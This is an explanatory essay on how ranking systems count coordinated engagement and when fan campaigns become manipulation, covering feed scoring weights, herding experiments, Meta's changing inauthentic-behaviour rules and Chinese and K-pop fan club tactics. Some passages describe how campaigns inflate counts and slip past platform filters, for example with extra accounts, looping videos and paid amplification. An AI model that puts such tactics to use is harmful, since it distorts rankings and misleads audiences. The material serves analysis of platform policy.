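# Telling genuine coordinated enthusiasm from manipulation in ranking systems

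## How rankings count people, and what coordination does to the count

A ranking system orders items such as posts in a social feed, songs in a chart, products on a review site or entries in a public contest. Most such systems record people's engagement (views, likes, shares, comments, streams and votes) and place the items with the most engagement, or the most expected engagement, nearest the top. Operators usually use likes as a proxy for something a computer can't measure, such as how much a viewer will value a post.

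Such proxies become harder to interpret when people act together. Fans may agree to stream a new single at the same hour, or an agency may pay strangers to praise a product. Both are coordination, meaning that several people or accounts act together towards a shared aim, openly or in secret, and both raise the count in the same way. People disagree about how ranking operators should respond. Some would punish only deception. Others would count organised people's actions in full, since organised people are still people. Some researchers would give extra weight to items that usually opposed groups agree on, and others think the problem is what the ranking measures.

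### From a click to a place in the feed

The simplest rankings add and subtract votes. On Reddit, where users post and vote on links and comments, a comment's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes. The site orders the comments in a thread by comparing those scores, according to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016).

Large feeds work less directly. X, formerly Twitter, has published the code of its "For You" feed, in which a model predicts how likely a given user is to like a given post, reply to it, share it and so on. The post's score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. According to ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*, filters first remove duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked. The system then scores the remaining posts, lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and adjusts the scores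 of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Finally, it sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list.

The operator chooses the weights, which fix the ranking objective, the quantity by which the system sorts. They can be very unequal. X's August 2026 release included the working values, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a link counted forty times as much as a like. The values also change. Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, a reading of the code that X released in early December 2026, reports that a like was by then worth 0.708 points and a "not interested" response subtracted 55.72, up from 43.2 in August. The system multiplies each figure by the predicted probability of that response. A one-in-ten chance of a like therefore adds about 0.07 points, and a chance of roughly one in 790 of a "not interested" response cancels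 it.

A high score brings exposure, and exposure brings more actions to record. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop: what people see changes what they do, which changes the data, which changes what people see next. Suppose one listener in ten presses the like button for either of two songs, on a site where 1,000 people an hour see the top slot and 200 see the slot below. One early like puts a song on top. After an hour it has about 101 likes and its rival has 20, even though listeners like both songs equally and everyone after the first voter gave an honest opinion.

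### Two campaigns, one log

Suppose 10,000 real people stream and like one song within an hour. In version A, they are fans who agreed to do it in a group chat that anyone can read. In version B, an agency secretly pays them to do it. The platform's log records the same accounts, song, actions and times in both versions.

Any rule that computes a song's position from that log alone must give the same position in A and B, because the log is the same in both. The facts that distinguish the two campaigns are in the chat, a contract and some bank transfers, all outside the log. The example assumes identical logs, but real campaigns may leave different traces, and how often they do is a question for research on detection.

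Version B has a long history. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (a 2025 study) mentions claques, which are groups of real people hired to clap or heckle at the theatre, and shill bidders, who collude with an auction's seller to place fake bids.

Arguments about such cases often treat three separate questions as one. Is the account real, meaning that the person or organisation it claims to represent runs it? Did its owner decide independently? Is anyone hiding who organised the action?

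| Case | Is the account real? | Did its owner decide independently? | Is anyone hiding the organiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 strangers who each found the song alone | Yes | Yes | No organiser exists |
| Version A: fans in an open chat | Yes | No | No |
| Version B: people whom an undisclosed agency pays | Yes | No | Yes |
| A record label that pays listeners and announces it | Yes | No | No |
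| One person who secretly runs 10,000 fake accounts | No | No | Yes |

Versions A and B differ only in the last column. Both pass a check that accounts are real, and both break a rule against acting together. The label that pays openly gets the same result as the fans, which some readers will find wrong. Payment also matters because it can produce streams from people who don't care for the song at all, even when it is disclosed.

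*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) also separates coordination from honesty, describing coordination in terms of actors, activities and goals. Version B fits the survey's description of astroturfing, the creation of a false appearance of grassroots support. Platforms don't judge coordination only by whether the accounts are real. The survey notes that in 2021 Meta, the owner of Facebook, introduced a category for networks of mainly authentic users who organise to do harm.

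Version A can also mislead, even though nobody in it lies. Someone who looks at the chart the next morning and doesn't know about the chat may conclude that 10,000 people separately came across a song and liked it. That reader has overestimated how many people found the song independently, and statistics can be used to measure by how much.

### How many opinions are in 10,000 votes

Whether an account is real and whether somebody is hiding an organiser are, at least in principle, yes-or-no matters. Independence comes in degrees. The usual measure is the effective number of independent opinions, the number of unrelated people whose votes would carry as much information as the votes of a correlated group:

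$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Here n is the number of voters and r is the correlation between any two of their votes. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler, who worked out in 1985 how many independent experts a group of correlated experts is equivalent to.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of an average. Suppose each vote has variance v. The average of n independent votes then has variance v/n, so the noise shrinks as the crowd grows. If every pair of votes has a positive correlation r, the variance of the average is v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, which is larger because errors that people share don't cancel. Setting this equal to v/n_eff and solving gives n_eff = n/[1 + (n − 1)r].

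The effective number of voters in a crowd of 10,000 falls from 10,000 at r = 0 to about 909 at r = 0.001, about 99 at r = 0.01, and about 10 at r = 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 is so weak that nobody would notice it by watching two of the voters. Adding more people hardly helps, since for any fixed positive r the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Doubling the crowd to 20,000 at r = 0.01 raises it from 99.0 to 99.5. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) reaches the same limit for automatic classifiers that vote, where a large collection with a correlation of 0.1 behaves much like ten independent ones.

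We can't tell from r alone whether a high correlation comes from foul play. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the number of pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, so together they counted for about as much as 1.6 independent forecasts. All thirteen people worked from the same five pieces of information, which is enough to explain the correlation without collusion. In the paper's general model, shared cues and similar ways of weighing them produce correlation even if people don't communicate.

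Instruction can also produce this correlation. In the model of *Bridging Dependence* (2026), voters follow an opinion leader with probability π, and any two votes then have covariance π²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. If leader and followers are equally likely to vote yes, r is π². A crowd whose members follow the leader one time in ten has r = 0.01, and so does a crowd with mildly similar taste and no leader. In both cases, ten thousand people count as about 99 independent voters. Estimating r takes many votes on many songs, or an assumption about how people behave, so one busy hour of voting isn't enough on its own.

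The formula has limits as a basis for ranking because it concerns the variance of an average. A majority vote can do better than the effective number suggests, since its accuracy depends on the pattern of dependence as well as its average strength. *The Phases of Hierarchy* considers a crowd in which everyone copies a single vote with probability r and otherwise votes independently. Suppose each of 10,000 people picks the better of two songs 60% of the time, and r is 0.1. In nine cases out of ten, they vote independently and the majority is almost certainly right. In the tenth, they all copy one vote, which is right 60% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 96% of the time. With the same inputs, the approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which treats the crowd as having only n_eff voters, gives about 74%.

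A second limit is that the formula takes n as given, although the size of a crowd can itself be evidence. In version A, the turnout of 10,000 is some evidence of how many people care about the song, while in version B it mostly reflects the agency's budget. And if a chart exists to report how often people played a song, rather than to estimate how good it is, the correct count is 10,000 whatever the value of r.

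### Does an early push last?

Two older experiments with real people suggest that a burst of activity often has a lasting effect on a ranking, which makes all this matter more.

The first is Music Lab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported in 2006 in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so in effect they ran the same market eight times. They used the choices of the group that saw no counts to measure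 each song's quality.

In all eight worlds, success was more unequal than in the group without counts. It was also harder to predict, since a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere. In the first of two runs of the experiment, songs appeared in a grid at random positions. In the second, participants who saw the counts got a single column with the most downloaded song on top, and both inequality and unpredictability rose. Sorting songs this way is close to what a chart does, but the second run also changed the layout, so the rise can't be attributed to sorting alone.

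The worlds in Music Lab diverged because of who happened to arrive early and what they happened to pick, without anyone promoting a song. A follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, deliberately showed participants false counts that reversed the true order of popularity. Among 12,207 participants, the false popularity of most songs became real over time, although the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

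A smaller push can have the same effect. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. According to iiab.live's *Social influence bias*, 4,049 comments received one artificial up-vote at the start, 1,942 received one artificial down-vote, and the rest served as a control. Comments were assigned at random, so the artificial votes had nothing to do with quality. This mattered because, as Aral explained to MIT News, a comment may have a high score because it is good or because earlier votes attracted more, and ordinary data rarely allow anyone to separate the two.

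The first person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see a control comment, and up-voted comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. UPI (2013) reported that the first viewer of a down-voted comment was also more likely than a control viewer to vote it up, which Aral interpreted as people correcting a negative vote they distrusted. They did not correct positive votes. This asymmetry favours a campaign that promotes its own song over one that tries to bury a rival's.

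The 25% effect of one vote on a comment can't simply be scaled up to estimate the effect of 10,000 streams. Both experiments also tested how people respond to a count they can see. A modern feed responds to the counts too, so they have an effect even if nobody looks at them.

### A coordinated push inside a recommender

Li and colleagues set out to isolate that channel. Their simulation had 200 users and 1,000 items, 40 of which were targets promoted by a group of coordinated accounts. Over 30 steps, the coordinated accounts interacted with the targets, the recommender updated, and every other user received a list of ten items and responded to it. The main measure was the targets' share of places on ordinary users' lists, minus their share in a matched run without the campaign. The researchers repeated this with news, film and music data, ten times each.

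When the system recommended items at random, the campaign gained nothing. When it ranked by popularity, the targets gained about 3 percentage points of the available recommendation places with the news data, 14 with the film data and 47 with the music data from LastFM. With a ranker that combined popularity with personal taste and freshness, the gains were 8, 16 and 39 points respectively. The campaign's success therefore depended on both the ranking rule and the listening or reading habits in the data. Li and colleagues suggest that people's repeated listening to the same artists may explain the music result, but they did not test this.

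The gain from coordination depended a good deal on the details of the ranking method. On the same music data, it was 26 points with one common method and 1.5 points with another. Both methods infer taste from past interactions, but they differ in how they weigh the items a user has and hasn't interacted with. In a separate test with films, coordinated profiles that interacted only with the target failed to promote it. Profiles that also interacted with popular films began to work reliably once their number reached about 25% on the study's scale, and even then the gain was only 3 to 4 points. Coordinated accounts in that test did better when their activity overlapped with what other people watched, as real fans' activity usually does.

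The simulated users are the weak part of the study. The researchers wrote the rules for their responses and, for films and music, did not calibrate them against human behaviour. For news, they fitted a click model to real records, but it predicted held-out clicks only moderately well. With this model, the campaign's gain rose from 8.5 to 10.2 points. The main measure is at least taken from the lists before anyone clicks, though it only records what people had the chance to see, not whether they liked it.

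The simulation also can't show that acting at the same moment is what makes a campaign effective. The tightly coordinated campaign generated 1,120 interactions with the targets and the looser one only 552, so the two differed in volume as well as timing. Li and colleagues add that their labels for the accounts don't imply that real accounts behaving this way are automated or deceptive. A fan chat could produce the 1,120 interactions as easily as an agency could. With the music data, the same number of interactions also produced a smaller share of attention as the simulated audience grew from 200 to 1,000, but this gives a large platform little protection if the campaign can grow as well.

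## The view that manipulation means deception

On this view, a ranking operator can test any campaign by asking whether it hid who was behind it. People may organise as much as they like, and be calculating about it, provided they do it openly. This test allows version A of the song campaign and rejects version B. Checking for real accounts or independence can't separate the two, so the deception test comes closest to what bothers most people about version B.

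Facebook turned this test into policy. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher, then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, argued in 2019 that manipulation campaigns differ from ordinary political speech because their operators conceal which organisation is responsible, make it look more popular or trustworthy than it is, or dodge enforcement. People who worry about information operations usually ask instead whether a post is hateful, threatening or false. But most posts from these campaigns aren't provably false, and would be acceptable political speech if an authentic audience had shared them. A rule about content would therefore miss most of the campaigns or stop ordinary people from saying the same things.

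A platform that judges conduct in this way doesn't have to decide which songs or parties deserve support. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a Polish operation that invented both left-wing and right-wing characters and had each post in groups that matched its supposed politics. A moderator reading the posts one at a time could easily have taken them for ordinary partisan opinion, but the offence was that the same operator was behind them all.

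Campaigners can also comply with the test easily. A union or fan club that says who it is can keep organising, and its audience can weigh the result. Someone who knows that an agency bought 10,000 likes can discount them, much as newspaper readers discount an advertisement.

It is hard to decide which mistakes should count. Nobody in version B lies about their identity, but the audience is wrong about why those people acted, and so about how popular the song is. A deception rule covers version B only if it counts that kind of mistake, and Meta's rules have differed over the years on whether it counts.

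### Meta's definition from 2018 to the present

*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook* (Rogers and Righetti, 2025) traces the idea to a white paper that Facebook's security team published in 2017. The team wrote about "false amplifiers", meaning inauthentic accounts that act together to manipulate political discussion. Its broad examples included repeated likes and Pages set up to spread heavily biased news. In 2018 Gleicher introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", or CIB, for groups of people or Pages that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. This definition covers paid strangers who pose as spontaneous fans, even under their own names, because they mislead others about what they are doing.

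In 2019 Facebook gave inauthentic behaviour its own section in its rules, with two tiers. The early text is in the change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*. The lower tier banned people from using accounts, Pages, groups or events to mislead others about the popularity of content, among other things. The accounts didn't have to be fake, so version B broke this rule. The upper tier was CIB, which now required several accounts or Pages working together, with fake accounts central to the operation, so it didn't cover version B.

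Gleicher wrote that Facebook would remove every account directly involved in CIB, including real ones, but might respond to lesser inauthentic behaviour with a warning, a temporary restriction or a lower ranking. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020) added that his teams routinely acted against the lesser kind, and he acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive conduct. CIB got most of the publicity. By May 2021 Facebook had uncovered more than 150 CIB campaigns in more than 50 countries, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021).

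A later version of the rule, whose rationale Rogers and Righetti date to 2022, kept the popularity clause but applied it only to "inauthentic Meta assets". Meta also listed banned tactics, including connected networks that deliver fake engagement in ways designed to look authentic. This description fits one person with 10,000 invented accounts well, but not 10,000 people with one account each, so the rule had probably stopped covering version B before Meta removed the popularity clause.

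The current text has no such clause. Meta now forbids using inauthentic assets to deceive others about the identity or origin of an audience or of the entity the assets represent. It also forbids using them to evade enforcement or to abuse the reporting system. The revision that removed the mention of popularity also cut the list of tactics and, from the rationale, a sentence against artificially boosting content.

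Meta probably made this change between late 2024 and December 2025. Rogers and Righetti, writing in late 2024, still treated the 2022 wording as the latest. Meta's December 2025 threat report defined CIB by its use of "false identities", a phrase added to the policy in the same revision that removed popularity. The revision was certainly in place by March 2026, when *Inauthentic behaviour*, the British edition of the policy, carried the new rationale.

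Here is how the successive wordings apply to the two campaigns, going by the text alone. Meta could read its own rules differently.

| Wording | What it forbids | Version A (open fan chat) | Version B (secretly paid people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIB, 2018 | Working together to mislead others about who you are or what you are doing | Allowed | Arguably forbidden |
| Inauthentic behaviour, 2019 | Using any accounts to mislead people about identity, origin or popularity | Allowed | Forbidden |
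| CIB, 2019 | The same, in concert and with fake accounts at the centre | Allowed | Not covered |
| Inauthentic behaviour, later version | Using inauthentic assets to mislead people about identity, origin or popularity | Allowed | Probably not covered |
| Inauthentic behaviour, current text | Using inauthentic assets to mislead people about identity or origin | Allowed | Probably not covered |

Rogers and Righetti see the rule as having steadily narrowed up to 2024. Facebook first aimed it at "people or organisations" in general and later at "adversarial threat actors", so networks that it would once have removed can now stay. The latest revision only partly continues the trend. Meta removed popularity from the definition, but it also dropped the requirement that a CIB operation primarily seek to manipulate public debate, so the definition can now include purely commercial networks. "False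 identities" may also cover more than the "inauthentic accounts" it replaced, since a real person can use a real account to run a Page that poses as a local newspaper.

### What covers popularity now

Meta's *Inauthentic behavior* standard for advertisers still forbids them from using inauthentic assets to deceive anyone about the popularity of their content. For everyone else, the nearest replacement is the *Spam* policy, which forbids buying, selling or exchanging likes, shares, views and follows. This ban covers version B whether or not the accounts are real.

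The rule doesn't require deception, though. One of Meta's examples is an offer to give an iPhone to anyone who likes a page, which misleads nobody if the iPhone exists. A record label that openly paid listeners for likes would break the rule just as the secretive agency would. So Meta, the company most closely associated with the deception test, would today punish version B mainly for the payment, and disclosing the payment would be no defence.

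Meta's ranking rules have been looser still about what they penalise. In late 2024, under its *Inauthentic sharing* guideline, Meta reduced the reach of people who artificially boosted engagement, for instance by pushing the same post at high rates through many seemingly separate Pages. Part of its stated reason was that the feed should represent the whole community, not only people who share excessively. An openly organised crowd can also make a feed less representative. Under its *Pages predicted spam* guideline, from about the same time, Meta demoted Pages for "asking Page fans to share the content", as well as for using fake engagement. A band that used its Page to ask fans for shares could have lost reach without deceiving anybody.

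Meta took a different approach in *Posts that indicate suspicious virality*. In early 2025 it reserved the right to limit a post that spread unexpectedly widely until the poster verified their identity or staff reviewed the content. This fits the deception view better, because an honest poster can end the restriction by showing who they are. But verifying the poster gives the platform no information about the 10,000 people who shared the post.

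Other large platforms have said less about what they mean by coordinated deception. Rogers and Righetti cite an analysis by the non-governmental organisation EU DisinfoLab, which found that Google, YouTube and X had not defined CIB well. The platforms' rules on engagement are more specific. In early 2025, X allowed users to coordinate in support of a cause, but forbade them to coordinate or pay for "artificial" amplification, even if each person used only one account. Version B clearly broke that rule, and version A broke it only if an hour of planned streaming counts as artificial. YouTube treated engagement as legitimate when a person's main intention was to interact with the content, and as illegitimate when the only purpose was money, so it would have counted the fans and rejected the paid crowd. TikTok banned the trade in services that inflate engagement, a rule that would have applied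 to the agency but not to the chat.

Reddit has been the exception because it has long told users not to form groups that vote together. Version A would break its rules even though the fans hid nothing. Reddit's rule protects the independence of votes, which the deception test excludes by design.

### Hidden sponsors behind real accounts

In September 2020, the Washington Post reported on a coordinated social media campaign much like version B, directed by Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA. WIRED's *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms* recounts that most of the messages were comments and replies under news posts on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram, and that they generally cast doubt on the electoral process or played down Covid-19. The Post found that the campaign paid teenagers, at least some of whom posted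 from their own accounts without mentioning the organisation. Turning Point Action called the campaign sincere activism by real people.

Twitter and Facebook removed accounts in response. In October Facebook banned Rally Forge, the marketing firm that ran the effort, after finding it had used fake accounts. Those fake accounts made the severe penalty straightforward. If every teenager had used one real account, Facebook's definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior at the time would not have applied, and it would have had to rely on the lower tier.

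The organisation's defence deserves an answer, since some of the teenagers may well have believed what they posted. But on the deception view, their sincerity doesn't settle whether the campaign was manipulation, because a reader who saw the same argument under twenty news stories had an interest in knowing that one organisation had paid for all of it.

Sponsors can hide from the participants as well as the audience. In its report on mid-2025, Meta described two campaigns in sub-Saharan Africa, probably run on behalf of people in Russia, that relied on local freelance social media managers. The freelancers used their authentic accounts, and in most cases Meta had no evidence that they knew about the Russian backing. In the larger campaign, Meta removed 67 Facebook accounts, 70 Pages and two groups. About 621,400 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and the network had spent about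 $107,300 on advertisements.

Meta could remove the freelancers because they had done other things wrong. They had created Pages that posed as local news outlets, run political advertisements without declaring them, and used fake accounts to return after earlier removals. If the sponsor had paid them only to like and share existing posts, Meta would have had far fewer grounds for removing them. The sponsor also lost little from the removals, since Meta saw operators quickly replace social media managers whose accounts it had removed. The sponsor had probably deceived most of the people who lost their accounts and part of their livelihood, too.

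Rogers and Righetti looked for coordination without assuming it was deceptive. They collected Facebook Pages and groups that had repeatedly posted the same links within 60 seconds of each other, and kept the most coordinated 1%, those that had done this with at least 23 links. This left 743 Pages and groups in 19 networks. One network was an influence operation, a set of anonymous Czech Pages that all shared a source classified as disinformation. Others belonged to media groups, political supporters, gambling advertisers and scammers.

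In both the influence operation and the media groups, all the members shared everything, so the researchers could tell them apart only by looking at who ran the Pages. Even then, some were more open than others. The Czech Pages disclosed nothing. A network linked to the Daily Wire, an American conservative media company, used Pages with grassroots-sounding names that did not disclose their connection to it. Supporters of Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then president of Mexico, openly gave their names and political loyalty.

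Rogers and Righetti argue that the Daily Wire network would have been a candidate for removal under the 2018 definition but was not under the 2022 wording. Their sample can't show how common such cases are, because it grew from a list of accounts that had shared problematic content and includes only extremely coordinated ones. It does include a network that did not disclose its sponsor to readers but was still within the rules, as the researchers read them.

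### Harm by people who hide nothing

A deception test does not cover people who organise openly to do damage. Facebook faced this problem after the American presidential election of November 2020, when supporters of Donald Trump built groups under the slogan "Stop the Steal" to promote the false claim that he had won. Most of the participants were real and open about their aims. An internal review, which BuzzFeed News published in April 2021, found that the company had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm" at the time. Staff had judged each group and Page separately and removed it only once it had broken enough rules.

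In 2021 Facebook responded with a category for networks of mainly authentic accounts, "coordinated social harm", which applies only when members systematically break its rules and cause harm on or off the platform. It first used the category that September, against accounts linked to Querdenken, a German movement that opposed Covid-19 restrictions. The company cited health misinformation, incitement to violence and links to offline violence. It did not ban all discussion of the movement.

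The free-speech objection is that the new rule gives up most of what made the deception test attractive. Staff have to judge content, because the network's offence is what its members post. They also have to decide when a movement is responsible for its worst members. Many protest movements attract some people who threaten others, and a company that removes the whole network also silences members who did nothing wrong and could not have avoided removal by disclosing more, since they had hidden nothing.

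A defender of the rule can reply that organised harm is often worse than the sum of its posts. If a hundred people each send one journalist a message that is just within the rules, a reviewer who reads each message separately will miss what is happening to the journalist. I think this reply works for harassment, where the target can be identified, but is weaker for a broad political movement. It also supports a separate rule about harm, and doesn't show that Querdenken's followers were manipulating anyone's count.

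Platforms can also penalise open organisers for reasons unrelated to deception. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that security systems had detected bursts of activity from a tool using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and that automated protections had wrongly taken the account down.

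Meta never accused the coalition of hiding who it was. By either explanation, Meta's systems had reacted to the rate or pattern of activity, which a busy day of protest can easily produce. This was a false positive, a legitimate group treated as a threat. The wording of the CIB policy did not prevent it, because a platform with a careful rule about deception can still suspend honest people under a cruder one.

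### Matters of degree

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek doubts that the careful rule is as neutral as it sounds. In a 2020 Slate essay, excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean*, she wrote that coordination and authenticity are "not binary states but matters of degree". Little online content is wholly authentic or free of attempts to game the algorithms. Whoever decides how much is too much therefore makes a value judgement, and Douek expected all sorts of actors to exploit the ambiguity.

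The song campaign could become deceptive gradually. Suppose the label sends the fans in version A a streaming schedule, then gives the chat's moderators free concert tickets, later pays them a small salary, and finally pays every member a few pence per stream. If each step is a little less public than the one before, version A has become version B, and it's hard to say which step made the campaign deceptive.

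A rule can divide a continuous scale, as speed limits do, but drivers can read the limit on a sign. Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) depends on whether an operation is "particularly sophisticated" and whether false identities are "central" to it, and outsiders can't check how the company applies either term.

In *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025) propose replacing Meta's concept in research. They define manipulation as the orchestrated activity of multiple accounts to make content more visible and deceive audiences. The important change is separating the intent to manipulate from the authenticity of the accounts. Version B then counts as manipulation, even though every account is real, because the agency means to deceive. The African campaigns also count because the sponsor had that intent, though most of the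 freelancers probably didn't share it.

Intent doesn't appear in a platform's log, so researchers have to infer it. *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* draws on 62 empirical studies to identify three things that outsiders can observe: a campaign's scale, how elaborate its content is, and how well it disguises itself. Dividing each into high and low gives eight types of campaign, seven of which have recognisable real examples. Good disguise is a sign that the sponsor has a lot at stake. The paper links these features to the sponsor's choices through an expected-utility model:

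$$EU_i = p_{W_i}U_W - (1-p_{W_i})C_F - p_{D_i}\,p_{P_i}\,C_P - C_i$$

A campaign of type i costs C_i. It succeeds with probability p_W, and success is worth U_W to the sponsor. If it fails, the sponsor bears a cost C_F. The remaining term, the expected punishment, is the probability of detection times the probability of punishment times the cost of the punishment.

Suppose the agency in version B spends £20,000 on a campaign with a 60% chance of success. Success is worth £100,000 to the agency, and failure costs it a further £10,000. Without punishment, its expected gain is £60,000 − £4,000 − £20,000 = £36,000. If the platform has a 10% chance of detecting the campaign and a 90% chance of punishing the agency once it does, the penalty must exceed £400,000 to deter the agency. Closing the participants' accounts costs the agency almost nothing. A rule against deception can therefore place the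 blame correctly and still deter very little, unless the platform can penalise the sponsor.

Under the definition by intent, version A is also less clearly free of manipulation than it seems. The fans may want chart readers to take the song for a spontaneous hit, and may be counting on few people reading their chat. If that hope amounts to an intent to deceive, a good deal of ordinary fan activity is manipulation. If it doesn't, an agency could avoid the charge of manipulation by publishing its contract somewhere obscure. A workable rule would have to specify how visible a disclosure must be.

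### Verified people, machine-written posts

A newer kind of campaign, "cyborg propaganda", makes the idea of a false identity even harder to apply. A central organiser uses AI to write personalised messages, and verified people approve them and post them from their own accounts. In the song campaign, an app might send each of the 10,000 fans a different comment in roughly their own style, ready to post with one tap. The comments wouldn't look copied, and each would come from a real person who had agreed to publish it.

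Whether this deceives anyone depends on what readers assume. They are right about whose account it is and may be right that its owner likes the song, but they probably assume wrongly that the owner chose the argument and wrote the words. People have long signed form letters to politicians. A politician who receives 10,000 identical letters can see that someone organised them, but personalised text removes that clue.

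The participants may be pooling their influence, as workers do in a union, with software that helps people without time or writing skill to be heard. Or they may be lending their names to an organiser whose aims they don't know. The technology is the same in both cases, so the deception test depends on how much the participants know about the organiser and how much the audience knows about the arrangement.

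One proposed remedy is to regulate the coordination hub as a political action committee, the American legal form for groups that raise and spend money on elections and must report their finances. The hub would have to disclose how its messages originated and who was behind them. This closely follows the deception view because it puts the duty to disclose on the organiser and leaves individual supporters free to post. However, it would suit an election campaign better than a record label, and a hub abroad could ignore it.

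Another proposal is to give researchers a legal right to platform data, modelled on the European Union's Digital Services Act. Researchers could then look for groups of accounts that repeatedly take up the same themes. But the instructions pass through the organiser's app, so researchers could not find them in platform data alone, just as they could not find the contract in version B in the streaming log.

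The remaining proposal is risk standards that would penalise platforms for amplifying synthetically coordinated content. These would work even when nobody can identify the organiser, but they would also reduce the reach of an advocacy group that openly gave its members an AI writing tool. Democracies have the most capacity to adopt such measures but face the strictest legal limits on using them. Governments elsewhere face no comparable accountability for their own campaigns, which leaves international risk standards as the main means of enforcement across borders.

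## The view that coordinated fans and activists are legitimate participants

A campaign that hides nothing passes the deception test, but the operator of a ranking still has to decide how much its clicks should count. Those who see coordinated users as legitimate participants think the clicks should count in full. People already pool their votes in parties, their money in strike funds and their signatures in petitions. A signature on a petition still counts when a volunteer asked for it, and the clicks of the 10,000 fans in version A of the song campaign are much the same.

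Ignoring organised listeners would also favour those who can gain attention without them, such as record labels that can buy advertising and stars who already have an audience. A single listener has almost no influence over a large recommender, because one person's data is a tiny fraction of what it learns from.

These advantages are large. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) ran a recommender from the streaming service Deezer on Spotify playlists, and 10% of artists received 80% of the recommendations. Some of that is taste. But songs that appeared often in the playlists received about 1.8 times as many recommendations as their share of playlists would suggest, while many rare songs received none. Fans of BTS, a South Korean boy band, similarly complain that American radio stations won't play the group because it sings in Korean, according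 to The Intercept's *K-Pop Fans Are Getting Involved in U.S. Politics. Are They Activists?* In May 2018 they organised streaming of its new single to beat the American musician Post Malone in the charts, as a protest against an industry they thought promoted mostly white musicians.

The comparison with voting supports counting every person who takes part, but not every play, because an election gives each person one ballot while a fan can play a song repeatedly. Fan campaigns rely heavily on this repetition.

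### How a fan campaign works

For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), Xiao, Zheng and colleagues followed 43 organisers, or "core fans", from 12 Chinese fan clubs between 2021 and 2023. They interviewed all 43, as well as 15 ordinary members. Two of the researchers also did the fans' daily data work, liking, reposting and commenting for an hour or two each weekday.

Organisers first choose whether to target sales, votes in rankings or engagement on social media. They believe that brands and television producers look at all three when hiring celebrities. Fans can raise sales and votes by paying or voting again. Engagement is harder to raise because platforms try to filter out artificial activity, so organisers test which actions count and borrow instructions from rival clubs.

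A fan who worked at the company behind Weibo, a large Chinese social media platform, told one organiser that a topic was more likely to trend if people interacted with the topic's top post. Her followers tried this, the topic trended for about two hours, and she concluded that the advice worked. She had nothing to compare the result with, so the topic might have trended anyway.

The organisers then write instructions, usually as pictures, and keep them simple because fewer people join in when a task takes effort. One organiser wrote two guides to raising play counts on the video site Bilibili. On a phone, fans had to tap every 20 minutes, but in a web browser the video could loop by itself. She therefore made her appeals in the morning, when many fans were at work in front of a computer.

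Ordinary fans carry out the plan but have little say in it. Organisers estimate that about 10% of a club's followers do the simple daily tasks, 3% to 5% do the complicated ones, and up to 20% help with a big event such as an album release.

Guilt and favours, as well as enthusiasm, keep fans taking part in these campaigns. Organisers tell members that their idol has nobody else to rely on, a tactic that fans call "guilt-tripping". One organiser said that everyone did the work out of love, without any incentive, but also said that clubs consider this work when they give out priority access to concert tickets. These tactics don't make the campaigns illegitimate, since parties and unions use them too, but they do make 10,000 clicks weaker evidence that 10,000 people love a song.

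Extra accounts are a bigger problem. Xiao and colleagues reproduce a fan tutorial for making several "reservations" for a television drama on a Weibo service that normally allows one per user, which fans often do by registering additional accounts. Before a music award in 2018, an account that organised voting for BTS urged fans to open more Twitter accounts, and people retweeted its appeals more than 10,000 times. One fan listed 17 accounts, according to DFRLab's *K-Pop Goes Info Ops*. If people may pool their clicks as they pool votes, a ranking system should count that fan's first account in full and ignore the other 16.

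Fan clubs had repeatedly pushed celebrities up Weibo's trending list, so in December 2020 Weibo created a separate list for entertainment to stop celebrities from crowding out public news. This compromise let fans keep competing with one another while other users could follow the news.

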